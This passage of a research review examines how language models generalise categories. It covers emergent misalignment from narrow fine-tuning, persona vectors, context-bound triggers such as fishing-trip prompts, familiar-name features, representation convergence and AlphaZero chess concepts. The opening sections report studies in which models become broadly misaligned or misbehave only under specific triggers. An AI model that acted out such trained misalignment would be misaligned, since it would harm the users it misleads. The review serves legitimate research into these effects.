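| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuned with persona directions removed | 0.0 |
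| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5 |
| Not fine-tuned, persona directions added | up to 45.4 |
| Not fine-tuned, random direction added | 0.0 |

These results support the first two predictions better than the earlier evidence does, because the directions could not have been selected using the fine-tuned models. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice itself, with the score for that narrow behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero. If bad medical advice is one instance of a general category of reckless speech, blocking the category should block the medical advice too. But the same result would follow if the intervention left the model unable to represent any bad speaker. The random control also did not match the removed directions in how much the model normally uses them.

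Removing the directions only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about 36 percent, so they seem to matter more for forming the behaviour than for expressing it.

Nadaf's model had already gone through post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so the directions might have formed at that stage. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for earlier origins in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. At each stage they prompted the model to write about a character with a certain trait and about one with the opposite trait. The persona vector was the difference between the average internal vectors:

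$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy worked after 0.22 percent of pretraining. They may form even earlier, but the method requires a model that can write coherent text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet adding them to the finished assistant still brought out the traits. Persona directions can therefore form well before anyone trains the model as an assistant. The experiment did not test whether later fine-tuning uses the same directions.

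*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant. Because the stories never showed the assistant answering anyone, this transfer suggests that the model represents human characters and its own role in overlapping ways.

### Changing the examples

Researchers can test the third prediction by keeping the bad behaviour and varying the data around it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The model seems to have learned from the harmless recipes to associate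 the bad behaviour with fish and the sea.

Training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations produced a similar boundary. With mixtures of up to 90 percent insecure code, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent after training on 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent after training on 90 percent. Labels in the photograph experiments similarly redirected a model from shape to colour, but the examples in the code experiments limited where a behaviour appeared instead of defining new groups.

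The apparent source of the examples matters too. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight examples of harmful advice in the prompt, without fine-tuning. When the examples appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4 percent of later answers were misaligned if the advice was financial and 33.8 percent if it was about sports. When the same text appeared as documents, the rates were 0.7 and 1.0 percent. This fits the idea that a model uses examples to infer what role it should play, though learning from a prompt may work differently from learning through fine-tuning.

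### How often the lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 models with public weights, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They counted an effect only if the model trained on insecure code behaved significantly worse than the one trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour. Of the 12, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs.

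Model size correlated with the strength of the effect ($r = 0.67$), which might mean that larger models have broader or better-connected categories. But the effect does not strictly require a large model, since Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model became clearly misaligned after training on bad advice. The size threshold may apply mainly to insecure code, which also had a weaker effect than bad advice in GPT-4o.

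Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. This is some evidence against the idea that a model learns to write insecure code by adopting a malicious persona, since the persona should appear early. However, the persona might be active before it affects answers enough to detect. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature was already more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Neither study tested this directly by following the feature and the coding skill through the same training run.

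A small set of good examples can also reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code and restored almost all its good behaviour in 35 steps of four examples each. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes most of the apparent fast recovery in its own experiments to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, quick recovery largely disappeared as a general pattern, and models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Nobody appears to have checked the GPT-4o result for this length effect.

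### Personas, distances or lost safety training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to explaining the effect by an evil persona. They propose that bad behaviour spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training requests. Before fine-tuning, they computed the model's vector $h(x)$ for each test question and the average vector $\mu$ of the training requests. The distance between them was

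$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

After fine-tuning, questions with smaller distances got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so distance probably predicts the harmfulness of individual answers less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that a model's vectors before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

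Li and colleagues argue that if a malicious persona were responsible, a model told to act evil should show the same pattern. They compared the two patterns for models trained on insecure code, again using the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to act evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
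| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 |

The averages are far apart, at −0.75 and −0.08, but the values behind the second vary widely. In Olmo, the instruction to act evil produced almost exactly the same correlation as fine-tuning. The comparison therefore rules out a uniformly evil persona in some models, but not a persona that the model adopts more readily in some contexts than in others.

Their evidence against one shared category is stronger. They measured the internal direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on different data. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but for medical advice and insecure code the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. Changing the format of the training data but not the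 content, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

Distance cannot explain everything. The secure-code control used the same requests as the insecure code, so $\mu$ and all the distances were the same, yet training on secure code did not cause misalignment. Distance helps predict which questions the training will affect, but the effect on those questions depends on the content of the training answers. Because the distances come from the model before fine-tuning, they support the general hypothesis that its existing representation influences which cases change together. They are evidence only against the narrower claim that a single persona category governs all of these cases.

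Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training, as the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial behaviour deteriorated more, which fits this explanation, although such models also have more room to get worse. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training cannot explain the whole effect.

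### Names the model recognises

A less dramatic example is how a model responds to unfamiliar names. An assistant should be able to say who directed *12 Angry Men*, but decline to name the director of a film that does not exist. Developers can fine-tune it on examples of declining, but they cannot list every unfamiliar name. The model could apply those examples to names they don't include if it already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

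Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 2, a Google language model available both in its pretrained form and as a chat model. They asked the pretrained model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature of an existing sparse autoencoder by

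$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names of each kind that activated the feature. To find a general distinction, they picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. It responded to "20 Angry Men" and to an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown. Reversing the subtraction gave a feature for known names.

To test causation, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the unknown-name feature made the smaller version of Gemma 2 decline nearly every question. Changing the model's weights so that nothing could write to that feature's direction made it decline far less often. As a control, they also raised ten random features. Raising the known-name feature reduced declining only slightly, but in one case made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. They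 concluded that fine-tuning had repurposed a distinction the model learned in pretraining.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined both features with more natural interventions. They reproduced the main effect, raising the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent on 400 questions about unknown names. But to do this they had to push the feature well beyond any value it normally takes. Setting it to a high but natural value changed the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, not clearly different from zero.

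They also matched questions about unknown names with questions about known ones and copied the feature's value between them. The measure was

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}{\mathbb{E}[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)]}$$

Here $c_0$ is the question about a known name, $c_1$ is the one about an unknown name, and $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the feature's natural values on them. $Y$ is 1 if the model declines and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 would mean the feature alone reproduces the whole difference. The model declined unknown names 27.7 points more often than known ones. Copying the unknown-name feature reproduced only 12 percent of that difference, or about 3 points, and copying the known-name feature reproduced 5 percent.

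A broader direction, computed from the average difference between known and unknown names in the chat model, did better. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27 percent of the difference, and removing it eliminated 61 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it reproduced 89 percent, but removing it eliminated only 7 percent, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. The pretrained model evidently distinguishes known from unknown names, and this distinction is related to declining, but the published features account for only a small part of whether the chat model declines.

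The results of other tests also depend on which direction researchers choose. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) raised the share of Polish questions a model declined to answer from 24 to 100 percent by pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" along a familiarity direction. Pushes of the same size in random directions produced only broken text. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones but did not make the model decline.

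None of these experiments varied the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to decline. One could fine-tune a model to decline questions about some unknown basketball players, then check whether it also declines questions about unknown films. Changing the model's distinction between known and unknown names before fine-tuning would test whether that distinction determines how broadly the model learns to decline.

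### Where the comparison breaks down

A photograph labelled "kingfisher" belongs to only one class in the benchmark, but the answer in a fine-tuning example may fit several categories. Flawed Python code could come from a beginner, a saboteur or a teacher. A model could decline a question because it lacks the facts or because the request is dangerous. Similar behaviour in two cases after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the model has put them in the same category.

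The categories are also not novel in the strict sense used for photographs, because pretraining text contains words such as "villain", "sarcastic" and "unknown", and many passages that describe characters in those terms. The fine-tuning data doesn't label the toxic persona, but the model has probably read thousands of names for it. Finding a persona that no text describes would be much harder than finding an endangered species that no caption names, since people can describe the same character in many ways.

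SimGCD also learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together, so the unlabelled ones keep influencing the groups. Fine-tuning happens after pretraining and often uses only the small set, without any pretraining text to help preserve the old categories. That may be one reason a few thousand examples can change so much, and why mixing in harmless examples changes where the behaviour appears.

Finally, a language model has no fixed list of outputs for known and novel categories. Researchers cannot count its spare groups or pair them with true classes, so they have to choose questions and score the answers. The choice of questions strongly affects the measured rate, as the original rates of 20 and 6 percent show. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in what they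 did wrong. Two models with the same rate may therefore have generalised from their examples in quite different ways.

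## Whether a model's own categories match human ones

People already had words for personas and unfamiliar names before looking for them inside a model. Researchers disagree about how typical such categories are. One view is that capable models converge on similar categories, mostly the ones people use, because any good predictor must track the structure of the world. Another is that a model's categories depend on its data, training objective and chance, so some will be foreign to us.

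The first view combines two claims, that different models learn the same categories and that these categories match human ones. The first claim could be true without the second, for example if every strong chess program learned the same idea and no human player knew it.

### The case for convergence

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) set out to test whether most abstract concepts people use are "natural". On this account, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. Someone waiting for a train needs to know its position and speed, but not the positions of its atoms. Such summaries are small, and a wide range of minds and machines should arrive at roughly the same ones. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that science could not work as it does unless this were often true.

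Wentworth ultimately wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment directly. *Natural Abstractions*, a later critique, separates the claim of convergence from Wentworth's mathematical description of abstractions. The claim could be true even if the description is wrong.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. It adds that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that networks tend to prefer simple ones.

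They derive exact convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events. A model sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from random pairs. The best representation $f$ then satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The left side is the similarity of two vectors, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often the two things occur together than they would by chance. If herons make up 1 percent of observations, reeds make up 2 percent, and a heron with a reed makes up 0.5 percent of nearby pairs, the logarithm is $\ln(0.005/0.0002) = 3.2$. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words. An image model and a text model would then learn the same similarities, and clustering their vectors would give the same groups.

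Real pictures and descriptions do not correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that models with access to different information cannot fully converge.

### The case for foreign categories

The best argument on the other side is that the same world can be summarised in many useful ways, and which are useful depends on what an observer can sense and needs to do. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world consists of differences in temperature, and a bat's of echoes. The Clevr-4 experiments gave an example from machine learning, in which two networks trained on the same pictures grouped the scenes differently, one by shape and the other by colour.

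People do not always form the same categories either. A reader commenting on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that abstractions differ across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though human brains are nearly identical in design.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) builds on a diagram by the researcher Been Kim that shows human and machine concepts as two overlapping regions. It proposes inventing words for the machine concepts that people lack. It also warns that using the same word for a human concept and a machine one can hide differences between them, such as those between a person's notion of sentiment and a model's.

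Agreement among current models is also weaker evidence about the world than it seems, because most of them learned from overlapping collections of human text and photographs. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Do independently trained models agree?

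Huh and colleagues compared models by their nearest neighbours. They took $n$ captioned pictures, computed vectors for the pictures with a vision model and for the captions with a language model, and listed each item's $k$ nearest neighbours under both models. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

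Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. At that score, a language model and a vision model shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 items, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or something important.

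*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can also score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares two models' similarities between all pairs of items at once. For unrelated vectors, its score rises roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models seem more alike. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score because they have more pairs.

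To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture. They found a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled scores rarely exceed and rescaled the real score:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

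The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that in one family of language models it turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85). They attribute this reversal to correcting a maximum over many layers. When they compared models at one fixed layer, either the middle or the final one, the correction did not reverse the trend. So it is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

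*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence extends beyond close neighbours. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. More capable models shared more links, but agreement weakened when the links also had to be similar in length. However, such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the shared ones, so the comparison mostly repeats the result for neighbours.

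Koepke and colleagues ran the most informative test for categories, because it varies how fine the comparison is. They enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million while still comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between the neighbours in an image model and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car might have any other vehicle as its neighbour. In a huge one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

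When the number of neighbours was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They would expect the shared categories because the models' internet data overlaps. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain the differences in detail.

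One of their results complicates this conclusion. When they correlated the models' distances between ImageNet pictures, the gap between vision and language models was not clearly larger for fine distinctions than for broad ones. For pictures within a single class, agreement between vision and language models was 77 to 85 percent of the agreement among vision models. For distances between whole classes, it was about 84 percent (0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar vision models).

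*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks, because similarity scores could partly reflect spurious correlations.

### Features that disappear on retraining

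Similarity scores compare whole arrangements of items. To compare individual categories, researchers can train two sparse autoencoders on the same model, starting from different random weights, and check whether both learn the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two sparse autoencoders one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The autoencoders shared 42 percent of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

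Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were still easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that features recurred much more often across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 than in Paulo and Belrose's results. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and a tenth in at most 5 percent. The dictionaries were smaller, with about 16,000 features, and only the output directions had to match, which may explain part of the difference. Much longer training reduced the share of unstable features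 to about 8 percent, where it levelled off.

The unstable features also mattered less. They tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing many of them changed the model's predictions only slightly.

Many of the features that change between training runs seem to be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder has three features at right angles to one another, and a second has a feature pointing midway between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.58$, too low to count as a match, even though it lies in the same three-dimensional space. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned similar spaces from run to run, although the individual features differed.

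These experiments retrained only the autoencoder, not the language model, so they show only how much chance affects a description of the model's categories. To learn how much chance affected the categories themselves, researchers have to compare separately trained models. Huh and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which Amil Dravid and colleagues found individual units in a range of vision models that responded to the same patterns.

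### Birds, furniture and typical examples

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

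The researchers ran k-means on each model's vectors for the items, with as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. OLMo-7B reached 80 percent of its final agreement after a tenth of its training.

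The models agreed with people much less on how typical each item was of its category. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name and correlated this with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. So the models put roughly the right items together without placing the typical ones closest to the category name.

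This is a narrow test of what a model has learned about typicality, because the main figures use the vectors for single words before the model has processed any context. A model could correctly answer that a robin is a typical bird even if its vectors for "robin" and "bird" are not especially close.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Their measure is the sum of the information needed to specify the groups and the spread of the vectors within them. K-means groups scored better on it than human categories, but k-means chooses its groups to minimise that spread, so it has an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

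Two other studies had different results on whether larger models are more human-like. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models were closer to people, but size explained only 16 percent of the variation in similarity, and the improvement was uneven across the ten aspects. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) examined how 21 models anchor the meaning of concepts, including abstract ones, and found that larger models were not reliably closer to people. The best model's answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the estimated agreement among people was 0.97.

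### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

A model trained on human text can acquire human categories by copying them. AlphaZero could not do this, because it learned chess only by playing against itself. Yet in 2022, Tom McGrath and colleagues found human-like chess concepts in its network. This is strong evidence that a model can arrive at human categories independently, although chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and the program has the same goal as human players.

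Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's vectors that separated them:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

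Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's vectors at step $t$ in the preferred and rejected continuations. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, keeps most entries at zero. The direction $v$ represents whatever AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

The method produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and ones that applied only to a single position. The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for the concept, trained it on example positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

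They then checked whether each remaining direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, and dropped another 27.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both stages.

The researchers also found signs that AlphaZero's games contain something new. They collected the network's vectors for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. At one late layer, the vectors spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones, even though the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. This comparison measures how the network responds to the two sets of games, not how many concepts human players have.

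Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's choices, they became better at finding such moves. In one position, most players would capture with the rook and continue their kingside attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the queenside.

People can therefore sometimes learn an unfamiliar machine concept. Four players are too few to tell how often this works, and many of the concepts were partly familiar, because they combined known ideas in ways that break the usual principles. The researchers had also discarded beforehand every concept that the student network failed to learn, which made success more likely.

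### Only categories with names get credit

Most other methods are stricter, because they give credit only for categories a person can name. Suppose one model distinguishes 80 kinds of object, all named, and another distinguishes the same 80 and 900 more that nobody has named. A discovery benchmark with the 80 named classes could give both models full marks. If the second model grouped the pictures by some of its other categories, it would lose points, even if those categories were real.

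Feature labels have the same limitation because a feature that fits no known concept stays unlabelled, as most features did in the protein model RumiFold. Matches show that a model has some human categories, but not how many others it has. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* adds that researchers want to find human concepts in networks and are therefore more likely to see them there.

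A convincing name for a feature is also poor evidence that the model has learned a category. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes autoencoders trained on a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Few of these features reappeared when the autoencoders were retrained, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Neighbour overlap avoids the problem of names, since it only measures whether two models place the same items together. But the items come from human collections, so a model's categories for things that people rarely photograph or write about would hardly affect the score.

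### Measuring what remains unexplained

One way to estimate the remainder is to measure how much of a model's internal variation an autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the GPT-2 experiments, standard autoencoders missed 10 to 14 percent. This share may include noise as well as undiscovered categories. It also excludes features the autoencoder found but nobody can interpret, so it could be far too low an estimate of what people do not understand.

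Koepke and colleagues compared image and language models, first using only the directions along which the vectors vary most. The correlation between the models' distances was highest, at 0.75, with three directions, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Pairs of image models continued to agree with each other when the weaker directions were included, as did pairs of language models, so those directions were not just noise. Each kind of model therefore has consistent structure that the other does not share, though this structure need not consist of separate categories.

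A more direct measurement would remove everything from the model's vectors except the features whose descriptions have passed a test on new examples, then record how much worse the model's predictions become. A small decline would mean that categories without names contribute little to prediction, however many there are, but a large one would not show whether the removed information was foreign to people or just poorly described.

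### Results that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about what happens when researchers change how they train a model.

| Test | If the world's structure decides | If data, objective and chance decide |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on data with little overlap | The same categories form | Categories differ with the data |
| Give models different objectives but the same data | Differences shrink as models improve | Differences persist |
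| Train more capable models | Agreement rises, even on fine distinctions | Agreement levels off |
| Compare unnamed features across separately trained models | Most recur | Many appear in only one model |

Koepke and colleagues provide some evidence on the third test. They found that among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with an image model. However, they used the same image model throughout, which may have limited the agreement.

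The last test would be the most useful, because it does not depend on names. If an unnamed feature appeared in models trained on different data with different objectives, it would probably reflect a real regularity that people had missed, and they might be able to learn it as the grandmasters did. If it appeared only in models trained on the same data, it could be a quirk of that data. Researchers would also have to retrain the autoencoder several times on each model to avoid mistaking chance differences between autoencoders for differences between the models.
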